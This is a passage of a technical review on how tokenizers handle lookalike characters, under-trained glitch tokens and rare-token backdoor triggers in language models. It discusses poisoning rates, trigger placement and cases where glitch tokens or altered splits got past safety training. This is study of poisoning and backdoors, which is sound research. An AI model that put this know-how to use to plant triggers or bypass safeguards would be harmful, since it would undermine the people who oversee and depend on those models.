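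In a tokenizer like Qwen3's, a Cyrillic е in the middle of "great" would probably be one well-trained token. In GPT-2's, it might be one token or two. Firestone and colleagues know of no experiment that trained otherwise identical models with the two byte-based designs, so it's hard to say whether either helps models handle odd characters better.

### How specific can a trigger be?

The table shows three alterations of "great" in each design. The toy vocabularies have only four multi-letter pieces, "great", "gr", "eat" and "at", and contain none of the odd characters. The byte-level tokenizer also merges the bytes E2 and 80 into one token. A tokenizer trained on English web text is likely to learn this merge because curly quotation marks and long dashes begin with those two bytes.

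| Alteration | Unknown token (BERT) | Byte fallback | Byte-level BPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abkhazian ҽ for the e | unknown token | gr, D2, BD, at | gr, D2, BD, at |
| zero-width space after the r | great | gr, E2, 80, 8B, eat | gr, E2 80, 8B, eat |
| multiocular o after the t | unknown token | great, EA, 99, AE | great, EA, 99, AE |

BERT's column has only two different results because its tokenizer deletes the zero-width space and turns the other two alterations into the same token. The columns for the two byte designs have three different results each. Every character added to the table would also get a different result, because UTF-8 gives each character its own byte sequence and these tokenizers keep all the bytes in order.

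Byte-based tokenizers that don't normalise their input always tokenize lookalike strings differently, but other tokenizers don't always do so. For example, a BERT tokenizer whose vocabulary lacks both characters produces identical tokens for "grҽat" and "gr℮at" (with the packaging symbol ℮, U+212E). Firestone and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that lookalike strings "would be tokenized differently by all tokenizers".

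Some evidence from deployed models suggests that the difference between two invisible characters survives tokenization. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) hid instructions in strings of two zero-width characters, one for 0 and one for 1. GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions when it had hints and could run code. It could hardly have done so if both characters had reached it as the same token.

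The unknown token makes an imprecise backdoor trigger. Suppose an attacker poisons a review classifier with words that contain ҽ. The model receives the unknown token instead, so the backdoor may also respond to a review that contains a rare emoji or a director's name in a script that the vocabulary doesn't cover. The owner could notice these false activations through a drop in clean accuracy, or by chance. Their frequency would depend on how common unknown tokens are in ordinary input. Unknown tokens are rare in edited English and much more common in social media posts.

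When a character is split into bytes, a trigger can be as narrow as one letter between two particular neighbours, but the model might learn a broader one. It might respond to the full sequence "gr", D2, BD, "at", or just to the token D2 anywhere, and both rules fit a poisoned dataset in which D2 appears only in the trigger. Lookalikes from the same part of Unicode also share bytes. The Cyrillic е is D0 B5 and the Cyrillic о is D0 BE, so if a tokenizer splits them into single bytes, a backdoor trained on one might partly respond to the other. If the tokenizer has a merged token for each letter, the two have no token in common, and a response to both is less likely.

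Altered characters can also change a model's output when nobody has planted a backdoor. Firestone and colleagues cite Geh and colleagues, who in 2025 got radically different answers from models by splitting the same prompt into different tokens, and in some cases got past the models' safety training. That attack needs control over the tokenizer. Firestone and colleagues suggest that lookalike letters could have the same effect without that control, because the letters themselves change how the tokenizer splits the text. They didn't test this, but it could raise the attack success rate of a model with no backdoor.

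### Tokens that hold part of a character

The tokens E4 BD and A0 each contain only some of a character's bytes, so neither can be turned into text by itself. Land and Bartolo call such tokens partial UTF-8 sequences. A tokenizer with byte fallback has only single-byte ones. A byte-level BPE tokenizer also has longer ones, partly because BPE keeps both parts of every merge in its vocabulary. If it builds a three-byte character in two merges, the two-byte intermediate stays in the vocabulary even if it is hardly ever used again.

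Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, found between 1,222 and 2,956 of these tokens in each of five vocabularies, around 1% of the entries. They suspected that models rely heavily on neighbouring tokens to interpret them. The token E0 A4, for example, can begin dozens of Devanagari letters that share only their place in Unicode, and the model identifies the letter from the next token. A pairing it has never seen might therefore confuse it, even if it has seen both tokens many times.

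To test this, they built pairs in which one token ends partway through a character and the next supplies the missing bytes. They kept a pair only if the tokenizer splits the resulting text into those same two tokens. The number of possible pairs ranged from 36,000 for EXAONE, a model from LG, to almost 1.5 million for Command R. From these they chose pairs that mix two scripts, which they assumed were very unlikely to occur in training data, and called them improbable bigrams. One example is サーミ能, three Japanese katakana characters followed by a Chinese character. The katakana ミ has the bytes E3 83 9F. The first token contains サー and the bytes E3 83, and the second contains the byte 9F and 能.

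Under-trained tokens also cause strange behaviour, so Jang and colleagues had to rule them out as the cause. They ranked each model's vocabulary using Land and Bartolo's measures of how well trained a token's embedding is, and discarded the lower half. For comparison, they made a second set of pairs from complete tokens with about the same ranking. They asked each model to repeat the phrase, using four differently worded prompts, and counted a failure only if the model got it wrong in all four.

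In a second test, they gave the models the same phrases but split at character boundaries, so サーミ能 became サー, ミ and 能. The table gives the share of phrases that each model failed to repeat.

| Model | Improbable bigrams | Pairs of complete tokens | Improbable bigrams, split at character boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
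| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The comparison with complete tokens isn't quite fair, because the improbable bigrams were chosen for mixing scripts and the complete pairs were not. Some of the gap could therefore come from the odd mixture of characters rather than the tokens. The second test splits the same text into different tokens. The failures almost vanish for Llama and Mistral Nemo, which makes the tokens the likely cause in those two models. EXAONE still fails on half of the phrases, so the text itself must be part of its problem. For Command R, the new split didn't help at all. Jang and colleagues wondered whether its vocabulary, about twice the size of the others, was a factor, but couldn't establish the reason.

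The tokenizer would never produce the new split, which also uses more tokens. Both differences should have made the task harder, so the improvement in four of the five models is stronger evidence than it looks. But the samples are small, at 71 phrases for Mistral Nemo and 100 for each of the other models.

Jang and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, in November 2025. Firestone and colleagues discussed the result but did not repeat the experiment.

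An altered letter in an English word doesn't usually produce an improbable bigram, which needs two adjacent multi-byte characters, normally from different scripts. Unaccented Latin letters are one-byte characters and can't supply a missing byte, so only a token that starts with a Cyrillic letter's own second byte can complete that letter's D0. The experiment by Jang and colleagues is still relevant because it shows that well-trained tokens in an unfamiliar order can have a large effect on a model, as a rare sequence would have to do to work as a trigger. But they planted no backdoors, and a model's failure to repeat a phrase is not the same as recognising it.

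### Why byte vocabularies allow invalid text

In UTF-8, a byte from C2 to DF must be followed by one continuation byte, a byte from E0 to EF by two, and a byte from F0 to F4 by three. Continuation bytes range from 80 to BF. Most random byte sequences break these rules and correspond to no text.

Firestone and colleagues prove that any vocabulary with even one partial token can produce such sequences. The argument is short. Let $V$ be the vocabulary, with each token written as its bytes, $V^*$ the set of everything that can be written by stringing tokens together, and $U$ the set of valid UTF-8 strings. A single token is already a (very short) string of tokens, so

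$$t \in V \ \text{and}\ t \notin U \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t \in V^* \ \text{and}\ t \notin U$$

and $V^*$ therefore contains invalid text. The proof covers byte fallback as well as byte-level BPE, because single bytes such as E0 are invalid alone. To avoid the problem, a vocabulary would have to consist only of complete characters. It would then need thousands of single-character entries to cover most text, and an unknown token or something similar for the rest.

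Invalid byte sequences mostly matter in what a model writes. Ordinary text is valid UTF-8 before it reaches the tokenizer, so an attacker who plants web pages can't use invalid sequences as triggers. But a model picks one token at a time, so it may produce an invalid sequence, such as the byte D0 followed by an English letter.

The theorem also explains a common bug in software that displays a model's output as it arrives. Converting E0 A4 and 85 together gives अ, but converting them one at a time gives replacement characters, the question marks that browsers show for broken text, because neither is valid alone. Four widely used programs for serving language models, including vLLM and Hugging Face's Text Generation Inference, had this bug and fixed it by holding back partial characters until the rest arrived. Firestone and colleagues found a related fault in SynCode, a tool that forces a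 model's output to follow a grammar. An older version crashed on all 100 of their emoji test cases. After they rewrote it to check bytes instead of characters, it crashed on none and got 62% right.

How often a model writes invalid text depends on its training. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of 355 million parameters on 80 billion tokens of English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Its vocabulary had only 8,000 entries plus byte fallback, so it saw many characters as bytes. The model's general ability to predict text levelled off after 2.1 billion tokens, but its ability to write valid UTF-8 did not level off until 4.2 billion.

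Moon and colleagues then gave the trained model the first two bytes of a character and scored what it wrote next, with partial credit for characters that were valid but unfinished. It scored 96.2% for common characters outside the vocabulary, 95.3% for rare ones and 87.0% for characters that were never in its training data. The drop for unseen characters is hard to interpret, because they all had four bytes and the others had three. These scores also measure only whether the output was valid. When the model had to finish a particular common character with a sentence as context, it produced the correct one 60.3% of the time.

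These results suggest that a byte-fallback model knows something about a character with no vocabulary entry, because it has seen the same bytes in other characters and learned some of the rules for combining them. An unseen lookalike would therefore be closer to a new spelling than to an untrained token. Moon and colleagues speculate that an attacker could use rare byte sequences to make a model produce incoherent output or bypass its safety filters, but they haven't tested this.

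### When some of the bytes are missing

Byte-based tokenizers keep unusual characters distinct only if their vocabulary contains all 256 byte values. Meister found that three of the tokenizers she had trained for *TokEval*, published in August 2026, had only 224. All three had been trained on English text alone. The training program creates single-byte entries only for byte values that occur in its sample, and merges can only combine existing entries, so a byte missing from the sample can never appear in any token.

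Thirteen of the 32 missing values don't matter because they never occur in valid UTF-8. The 19 that do matter included the opening curly bracket, which is common in program code, and the carriage return, which some systems put at the end of each line.

These tokenizers had no unknown token and deleted the missing bytes without an error message. Dropping the character is the second rule on Firestone and colleagues' list, but nobody had chosen it here. The deletion also made the models look better. Meister measured how well they predicted code in bits per byte, where lower is better. One affected model scored 0.371, while the same configuration with all 256 bytes scored 0.399. The affected model was never scored on the characters its tokenizer had deleted, such as the carriage returns in about 3% of the test documents.

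Tokenizers often lack part of the byte or character alphabet, Meister writes, and byte fallback is off by default in Hugging Face's Tokenizers library, which many developers use to train their own. A developer who trains a tokenizer on a narrow sample and leaves that setting alone may get one that drops characters.

Bytes missing from the vocabulary can affect a trigger in two ways. If all the bytes of an altered character are missing, the character vanishes, so an inserted letter leaves no trace and a letter that replaces an e leaves a plain typo, "grat". If only some are missing, different characters can become identical. A tokenizer that had BD but neither D0 nor D2 would reduce both the Cyrillic н (D0 BD) and the Abkhazian ҽ (D2 BD) to the single token BD. Encoding a sample of unusual characters, decoding the tokens, and comparing the result with the original can reveal either problem.

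## Which tokens has a model barely been trained on?

The under-trained token " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a Reddit username. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins wrote a series of blog posts about this and similar tokens, which some of OpenAI's models couldn't repeat when asked. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) credits them with popularising the repetition test that most later detection tools use in some form.

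Such a token would be unusually distinctive in a sentence. Whether altering characters could produce one for use as a trigger depends on where these tokens come from and what text produces them.

### How they get into the vocabulary

Developers usually train the tokenizer before the model, on a smaller sample of text. A string that is common in that sample but rare in the model's own training data gets a vocabulary entry but almost no training. Land and Bartolo could trace some examples in StarCoder2, a model for program code, because its developers published the tokenizer's training data. One file, which repeats placeholder Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be, accounts for several very long tokens. A file of solutions to a word game accounts for some names of Swiss German dialects, including "Ostschwizertütsch". BPE counts how often a pair occurs, regardless of how many documents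 contain it, so one repetitive file can create a token.

BPE also keeps fragments in the vocabulary after merging them into longer tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer contains " TheNitrome" as a step towards " TheNitromeFan", and Llama 2's contains " gepublic" as a step towards " gepubliceerd", the Dutch for "published". If the training text nearly always has the whole word, the model is hardly ever trained on the fragment. Land and Bartolo studied only BPE models and expect that unigram tokenizers, which don't build tokens from fragments, might give quite different results.

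Single bytes are another common source of barely trained tokens. UTF-8 never uses 13 byte values (C0, C1 and F5 to FF), so no text can train their tokens. Tokenizers with byte fallback, such as Llama 2's, also have byte tokens for unaccented letters that already have tokens of their own. The tokenizer always uses the letter's token, so the byte token stays untrained.

The remaining cases look like mistakes. Yi 9B, a Chinese and English model, has the tokens "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", probably because incorrect processing of line breaks in the tokenizer's training text left a stray n. Such mistakes are hard to undo because the vocabulary is fixed before model training begins. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026), a position paper, argues that they carry over into the deployed model and that developers seldom identify under-trained tokens.

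### Finding them from the weights

Land and Bartolo first turn each entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary into text and encode that text again. They call the entry unreachable if this produces a different token. They exclude unreachable entries and tokens that hold only part of a character, because neither kind works in an automatically written test prompt.

They then rank the remaining tokens by how under-trained their embeddings look. This uses either of two tables. The input table gives the model a vector for each token it receives. The output table gives each token a score as the possible next one. If $h$ is the vector the model has computed from the text so far, the score of token $i$ and its probability are

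$$z_i = E_{\text{out},i}\cdot h, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In the simplest form of training, with learning rate $\eta$, a step in which the correct next token is $c$ changes row $i$ by

$$\Delta E_{\text{out},i} = -\eta\,\big(p_i - [i=c]\big)\,h$$

where $[i=c]$ is 1 if $i$ is the correct token and 0 otherwise. For a token that is never correct, the bracket is always positive, so every step pushes its row a little further away from $h$. All tokens that never appear get similar pushes, and their rows end up pointing in roughly the same direction.

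To find that direction, Land and Bartolo take the output rows $r_1$ to $r_n$ of $n$ tokens they know to be unused, such as placeholders that developers reserve for later, and work out their average, $a$. They then calculate the cosine distance between each row and this average:

$$a = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n}{n}, \qquad C_i = 1 - \frac{a\cdot E_{\text{out},i}}{\|a\|\,\|E_{\text{out},i}\|}$$

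A distance of 0 means the row points the same way as the unused ones, and 1 means it is at right angles to them. If $a$ is (3, 4), the row (6, 8) has a distance of 0 and the row (4, −3) has a distance of 1. The row's length doesn't affect the distance.

A simpler measure, which needs no list of unused tokens, is the length (norm) of the token's row in the input table, $\|E_{\text{in},i}\|$. An untrained row keeps its small starting length or shrinks towards zero under weight decay, so a short row suggests an under-trained token.

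The input norm is a useful sign only if the input and output tables are separate. Some models, including GPT-2 and Gemma, have tied embeddings, meaning that one table serves as both. Every training step then updates every row through the output side, so a small norm no longer reliably indicates an unseen token. Land and Bartolo therefore use cosine distance for models with tied embeddings and the input norm for the others. The norm also depends on how the developers applied weight decay. An early version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained with no weight decay on its embeddings, so the input norm didn't work for it.

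Neither measure has a natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2% of tokens on the model itself. They use three prompts that make a normal token almost certain to come next. One prompt shows about 20 identical examples of output from a device that repeats its input. If the model gives a token a probability below 1% on all three prompts, they count it as confirmed to be barely trained.

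The developers of OLMo v1.7 provided its training token counts, so this method could be checked against real data. The measures tracked how often a token had appeared in training, over counts spanning ten orders of magnitude. Running the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191 as barely trained. Testing only the top 2% had found 175 of these, or about 92%.

### How many there are

The table gives some of Land and Bartolo's counts from 2024. The last column divides the confirmed tokens by the size of the vocabulary.

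| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 993 | 14 | 0.03% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

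Land and Bartolo estimate that severely under-trained tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. Their figure for Qwen1.5 is above that range and is probably an underestimate. More than 80% of the tokens they tested in that model failed, so many of the tokens below the 2% cut-off for testing would probably have failed too.

GPT-NeoX's developers trained both the model and its tokenizer on the Pile, a public collection of text. OLMo uses essentially the same tokenizer, but its developers trained the model on different data, and it has about 18 times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. GPT-NeoX is larger, but size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Pythia is about the size of OLMo, was also trained on the Pile, and has only 14. Weight decay may explain part of it. Unlike OLMo, GPT-NeoX and Pythia apply it only to the rows in use, which Land and Bartolo think may make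 under-training less severe. But models that use GPT-2's tokenizer show a similar pattern. GPT-J, which another team trained on other data, has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL.

Two other detection tools rely less on the details of weight decay. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024; not the group that tested lookalike letters) asked seven models, which used three vocabularies between them, to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. They called a token a glitch token if a model failed any of these tasks, and found 7,895 among 182,517 entries, or 4.3%. Many of these tokens lay close together in the embedding table, so they wrote GlitchHunter, which looks for clusters and tests only the tokens in them. Nearly every token it flagged was a real glitch token, but on average it found only 63% of all glitch tokens.

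GlitchMiner, the tool that Wu and colleagues wrote, looks for uncertainty. It asks the model to repeat a token $t$ and measures the entropy of the model's prediction over the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$:

$$H(t) = -\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}} P(v\mid t)\,\log P(v\mid t)$$

The entropy is near zero when the model is almost sure of the answer and high when it spreads its probability over many tokens. Measuring it for the whole vocabulary would be slow, so GlitchMiner estimates it for the 32 nearest neighbours of a token it has already measured, and tests the 8 most promising. On average across ten models, 612 of its first 1,000 picks were real glitch tokens, about 10% more than the best earlier tool found.

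The most recent counts come from *GlitchPatch* (October 2026), in which Tang and colleagues tested every vocabulary entry of ten open models with GlitchQuiz. GlitchQuiz is a set of repetition, spelling and counting tasks introduced in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026). The table shows the share of entries that failed in six of the models.

| Model | Failed any task | Failed to repeat the token |
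|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.8% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 11.9% | 6.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 13.2% | 7.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 19.5% | 9.6% |

These figures are far above Land and Bartolo's, but they don't show that the problem has grown. A model fails GlitchQuiz with one wrong answer, but it fails Land and Bartolo's test only if it gives the token almost no probability on each of three very easy prompts. GlitchQuiz also includes tokens that hold part of a character, which Land and Bartolo left out.

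Some of the failures probably have little to do with training frequency. The two Llama models have the same vocabulary, and Meta trained them on much the same data, yet the larger one has 28% fewer glitch tokens. Counting the letters in a token is also hard for language models in general. The failures therefore don't show that models have hardly ever seen a sixth of their vocabulary.

Closed models are harder to examine because their weights aren't public. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many tokens that were under-trained in open models with the same tokenizer. Tang and colleagues cite user reports of similar problems in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but these individual cases don't show how common the problems are.

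### Can altered characters reach them?

A lossless tokenizer outputs a token only where the text contains exactly that token's bytes. Changing one letter of "great" therefore can't produce " SolidGoldMagikarp" or most of the striking examples in Land and Bartolo's lists, such as " ForCanBeConverted". An attacker could write such a string out in full, but readers would notice it as easily as "cf" or any other odd word.

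Removing a space can produce a token that the model has barely been trained on. When Li and colleagues asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome, it gave a sensible answer. When they deleted the space in "The Nitrome", the tokenizer produced the single token "TheNitrome" and the model talked about curry dishes. In a similar case from Tang and colleagues, a model correctly describes "fort awesome" as an icon library but describes "fortawesome" as a game about building forts. Readers can see both changes, but few would find a missing space suspicious because it is an ordinary typing error.

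Fragments of ordinary words are probably easier to reach. In the toy tokenizer from earlier, the last merge joins "low" and "er" into "lower". Suppose the training text often contains "lower" but never "low" on its own. The model would then have no training on the token "low", and changing "lower" to "lowxr" would expose it, because the result is "low", "x" and "r". In general, a change exposes a fragment if it blocks the merge that would have absorbed the fragment but not the merges that form it, so the altered letter has to be elsewhere in the same word.

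Tang and colleagues found a real fragment of this kind in Qwen3.8. The token "rastructure" fails GlitchQuiz, and the tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from it. Judging from the merge rules, replacing the capital I with a Cyrillic lookalike would prevent the tokenizer from producing the full word and might well leave "rastructure" as a token, although the remaining letters could also merge differently. There seems to be no published count of how often a one-letter change produces an under-trained fragment. Typos in the training data must sometimes expose the model to fragments of common words, so the least trained fragments are more likely to come from rare words and names.

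Adding a rare character to a sentence should be the most direct way to give a model an under-trained token, because some rare characters have under-trained tokens of their own. Land and Bartolo found two in the Mistral models, a letter of the Limbu script and a code point that Unicode reserves for private use. Qwen has archaic Chinese characters and Korean syllables that are possible but don't occur in normal text. Few of these characters look like a letter that a reader would expect in the sentence, but ſ, an old form of the letter s, comes close. Gemma's vocabulary has many under-trained tokens that contain ſ, including the German word "müſſen", so writing a modern German word with the old letter can turn the whole word into one under-trained token.

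Byte tokens vary more in how much training they get. Some never appear in valid text, either because UTF-8 never uses the byte or, in a tokenizer with byte fallback, because every character that uses the byte has its own token. Land and Bartolo mention C2 and C3 as examples of the second case, because they begin only the characters with code points 128 to 255, such as é and ü. The byte tokens that a lookalike produces have usually had some training from other rare characters with the same bytes.

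The bytes F1 and F2 occur only in code points that Unicode hasn't assigned yet, so their tokens are probably under-trained. They are still reachable, because anyone can put such a code point into a text, and Land and Bartolo note that some web pages contain them. StarCoder2's vocabulary has no entry for F1. Its tokenizer replaces the byte with the end-of-document marker, so a single character containing F1 could make the model treat the text as finished.

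A rare character can also leave an under-trained token in the text. A byte-level BPE tokenizer can build a common three-byte character in two merges, first joining two bytes into an intermediate token and then adding the third byte, so the intermediate token normally doesn't appear on its own. If a rare character starts with the same two bytes but ends differently, the second merge can't happen and the intermediate token remains. Land and Bartolo think that many under-trained partial tokens arise this way, but they didn't test any of them with prompts. Jang and colleagues didn't test them either, because they deliberately left poorly trained tokens out of their experiment.

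Someone who poisons a dataset with ordinary text can use only the token sequences that the tokenizer itself produces, which also rules out some sequences of normal tokens. For example, a model that writes one token at a time can produce "no" and then "body", but a tokenizer given "nobody" returns a single token. Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, generated 1,000 texts of 100 tokens with each of three models and tokenized them again. Between 10% and 18% of the texts came back with different tokens, although fewer than 0.4% of the individual tokens were affected.

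The usual lookalikes, such as a Cyrillic е in "great", probably don't produce any of these under-trained tokens. If they work as triggers, it is more likely because they produce a rare sequence of tokens.

When an altered character does produce an under-trained token, the model may misbehave even if nobody has poisoned it. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each model, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them. When the researchers replaced the glitch tokens with other tokens for the same text, the figure fell to 6.1%. Anyone testing such a trigger therefore also needs to measure the attack success rate on an unpoisoned model, or they may mistake a glitch for a backdoor.

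## Why do models learn rare-token triggers from few examples, and do they keep them?

A model learns what a trigger means from the training examples that contain it. If the trigger is a common word, most of those examples are ordinary text in which the word appears with every label. If it is a rare token, nearly all the examples come from the attacker and have the same label. An attacker should therefore need fewer examples to turn a rare token into a trigger.

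Rarity should also help the backdoor last, because later training on clean text hardly ever involves a rare token and so may leave the association in place. Experiments partly support both ideas, but common words can also make good triggers, and a rare trigger puts the attacker at a disadvantage when one model learns from another.

### A counting example

Suppose an attacker plants 50 film reviews that contain a certain word and labels them all positive. The training set also has $c$ clean reviews with that word, half of them positive and half negative. The share of reviews with the word that are positive is then

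$$\frac{50 + c/2}{50 + c}$$

| Clean reviews with the word | Positive share of all reviews with the word | Planted share of all reviews with the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 75% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 50.5% | 1% |

The first row might describe a typo such as "mocie" and the last a word such as "actor". *BFClass* (Li, Mekala and colleagues, 2021) gives both as possible triggers for film reviews. A classifier that only counted labels would treat "mocie" as proof of a positive review and "actor" as almost no evidence either way.

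The last column matters because only texts that contain a token train its input row. With no clean uses, only the attacker's examples move the row, and they all move it towards values that the rest of the network treats as positive. With 5,000 clean uses, 99% of the examples that move the row are ordinary reviews, which adjust it to help the model understand such text.

A rare sequence of common tokens has only part of this advantage. The attacker may supply every example that contains the full sequence, so the positive share can still be 100%. But training on clean text keeps updating the tokens' embedding rows, so the model has to store the association somewhere else.

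### What the counting example leaves out

Unlike counting, training gives some examples more weight than others. The output-table formula in the previous section contains the factor $p - 1$ for the correct answer and $p$ for every other answer, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it. The same kind of factor scales the update to the trigger's row. If an attacker adds the trigger to a negative review and labels it positive, and the model gives "positive" a probability of 2%, the factor has a size of 0.98. For a clean negative review with the same word and the same 2% for "positive", the size is 0.02. The poisoned review's push on the trigger's row is therefore about 49 times as strong as the clean review's push in the opposite direction.

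This imbalance doesn't last, because as the model learns to call reviews with the trigger positive, it makes mistakes on clean negative reviews that contain the word, and the updates from those reviews grow. A model that could detect only whether the word was present would eventually need several poisoned reviews for every clean one, much as the counting example implies. But real networks also use the surrounding words, so they can learn to treat "director" in the middle of an unrelated phrase differently from "the director of the film".

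Counting also implies that one poisoned example is enough if there are no clean ones. But a network changes its parameters a little at a time, so it usually has to be trained on the trigger more than once. If it is trained on the same few poisoned examples too many times, it may memorise each whole example instead of the pattern they share.

### How much poison a common word needs

Li and colleagues measured the effect of frequency on BERT with the IMDB film reviews. They used words of different frequencies as triggers, inserted them at random positions, and looked for the lowest poisoning rate that gave an attack success rate above 90%. That rate rose almost in a straight line with the share of training reviews that contain the word. They drew a line along the lower edge of their results:

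$$\text{poisoning rate needed} \;\geq\; 0.092 \times \text{share of reviews with the word} + 0.15$$

The paper gives no units, but its list of minimum counts for individual words makes sense only if both quantities are percentages. The line is a lower bound, so an attacker may need more than it gives.

The table applies it to a training set of 42,500 reviews, the size they used. The counting column assumes that 90% of the reviews containing the word must be positive, which takes four planted reviews for every clean one that contains it.

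| Share of reviews with the word | Clean reviews with the word | Planted reviews needed, by counting | Planted reviews needed, by the BERT line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | at least 64 |
| 5% | 2,125 | 8,500 | at least 259 |
| 50% | 21,250 | 85,000 | at least 2,019 |

The counting example correctly predicts that the poison needed grows in proportion to the clean uses, but its estimate is far too high for common words. By the BERT line, 100 more clean reviews with the word raise the minimum by about 9 planted reviews, while counting predicts 400. For a word that never appears in clean text, counting predicts that one example is enough, but BERT needs dozens.

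The small slope suggests that BERT was learning something more specific than the presence of a word. In a later experiment, Li and colleagues used five trigger words at once, for example "young", "wrong", "actors", "director" and "something". Each word appeared in about 5% of the clean reviews, and the researchers poisoned 1% of the data per word. For each trigger, the training set therefore had about 425 planted reviews and about 1,000 clean negative reviews containing that word. The attack success rate averaged 94.9% across three such sets of words.

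If BERT had classified every review containing one of these words as positive, it would have misclassified about a tenth of all clean reviews. But its accuracy on clean reviews was 84.7%, compared with 85.0% for a model trained without the poisoned reviews. So BERT could evidently distinguish most of the inserted words from those that reviewers had written, probably because a word inserted at a random place seldom fits its sentence.

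Their tests of position also suggest that a trigger's placement affects how easily BERT learns it. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the attack success rate was 99.6% when "director" was always in the same position and 22.9% when its position was random. With random positions, the attacker needed almost twice as much poisoned data to reach 90%.

This makes frequency harder to interpret. "Director" is a common word, but it forms a rare pattern when it appears where nobody would write it. Similarly, a Cyrillic е between "gr" and "at" may be a common token, but its surroundings are almost unique. The evidence from common words therefore suggests that lookalike letters could work as triggers even if their tokens aren't rare.

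### When the attacker has plenty of poison

A trigger word's frequency matters much less when poisoned examples are plentiful. *BadNL* (Chen, Salem and colleagues, 2020) compared five trigger words on SST-5, a set of film-review sentences with five labels. The words ranged from "film", which occurs 1,162 times in the dataset, to the much rarer "emotional" and "colorful". All five had attack success rates above 95% at both the beginning and end of a sentence, and rare words had only "a slight advantage".

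By default, they added one poisoned copy of every training sentence, so half of the resulting data was poisoned. They don't restate the rate for this test, but if they kept the default, poisoned sentences outnumbered clean uses of "film" by about seven to one, and even the counting example would predict a small effect.

The test also measured frequency indirectly. The words it tested were "hidden" triggers, which the attack did not have to insert. For each sentence, the attack looked for a word whose meaning lay between the hidden trigger and a word that suited the sentence, so different sentences got different words. The frequency of "film" is therefore weak evidence of how often the model had seen the words in the poisoned text.

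Chen and colleagues found a clearer effect with grammar. One of their triggers rewrote a sentence in an unusual tense, the future perfect continuous ("will have been managing"), and worked nearly every time on IMDB and SST-5. When they used the present perfect instead, the attack success rate fell by about 10 points on IMDB, where 44% of reviews contain that tense, but by only 0.5 points on SST-5, where 5.3% of sentences do.

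Passive sentences showed a similar difference when used as a trigger. They worked 99.8% of the time on SST-5, where 0.7% of the data contains the passive, and 94.1% on IMDB, where 3.0% does. The experiments also used different kinds of model, a BERT for SST-5 and an older recurrent network for IMDB, so the gap can't be attributed to frequency alone. But the same trend appears for tenses within IMDB, so rarity can matter for grammatical patterns as well as for tokens.

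### Changing only one token of the trigger

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, came closer to isolating token frequency. They fine-tuned CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART to write one-sentence summaries of Java functions. The trigger was a line of code that prints a word only if 1 is less than 0, so it never prints anything. In the poisoned examples, a false sentence about loading data safely replaced the real summary.

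The frequency test varied only the printed word. It used 96 words of six lowercase letters, each appearing in between 0.1% and 1% of the training functions, and a separate model was trained for each combination of word and architecture. Every training set had 10,000 functions, 10 of them poisoned.

| Model | Correlation between word frequency and attack success | Share of the variation that this accounts for |
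|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | −0.22 | 5% |
| CodeT5+ | −0.11 (not statistically significant) | 1% |
| PLBART | −0.40 | 16% |

Rarer words made better triggers, but frequency accounts for only a small part of the differences in how well words worked. For CodeT5+, those differences were small, since every word had an attack success rate above 88%.

The design probably understates the effect of rarity in general, because the most common words were only ten times as frequent as the rarest. More importantly, the rest of the line was the same every time and included a comparison of 1 with 0, which is unusual in real code. A model could learn the trigger from that part and ignore the printed word.

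Wang and colleagues then tried six Greek letters and emoji that didn't occur in the training functions. In 17 of the 18 tests (six characters in three models), the attack success rate was above the average. Sixteen of the 18 backdoors never activated on 10,000 clean functions, and the other two did so once. The tokenizers may have split some of these characters into several byte tokens, which would make them rare sequences as well as new ones. But the characters stood alone inside dead code, not in the middle of an English word.

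Trigger length may also matter for altered characters, because an altered word often splits into more tokens than the original. Wang and colleagues added between one and ten words of similar frequency to the same line. With 5 poisoned examples in 10,000, the average attack success rate on CodeT5+ was 2.4% for one to five extra words and 29.6% for six to ten. They added whole words, so this is only indirect evidence about a word that splits into fragments.

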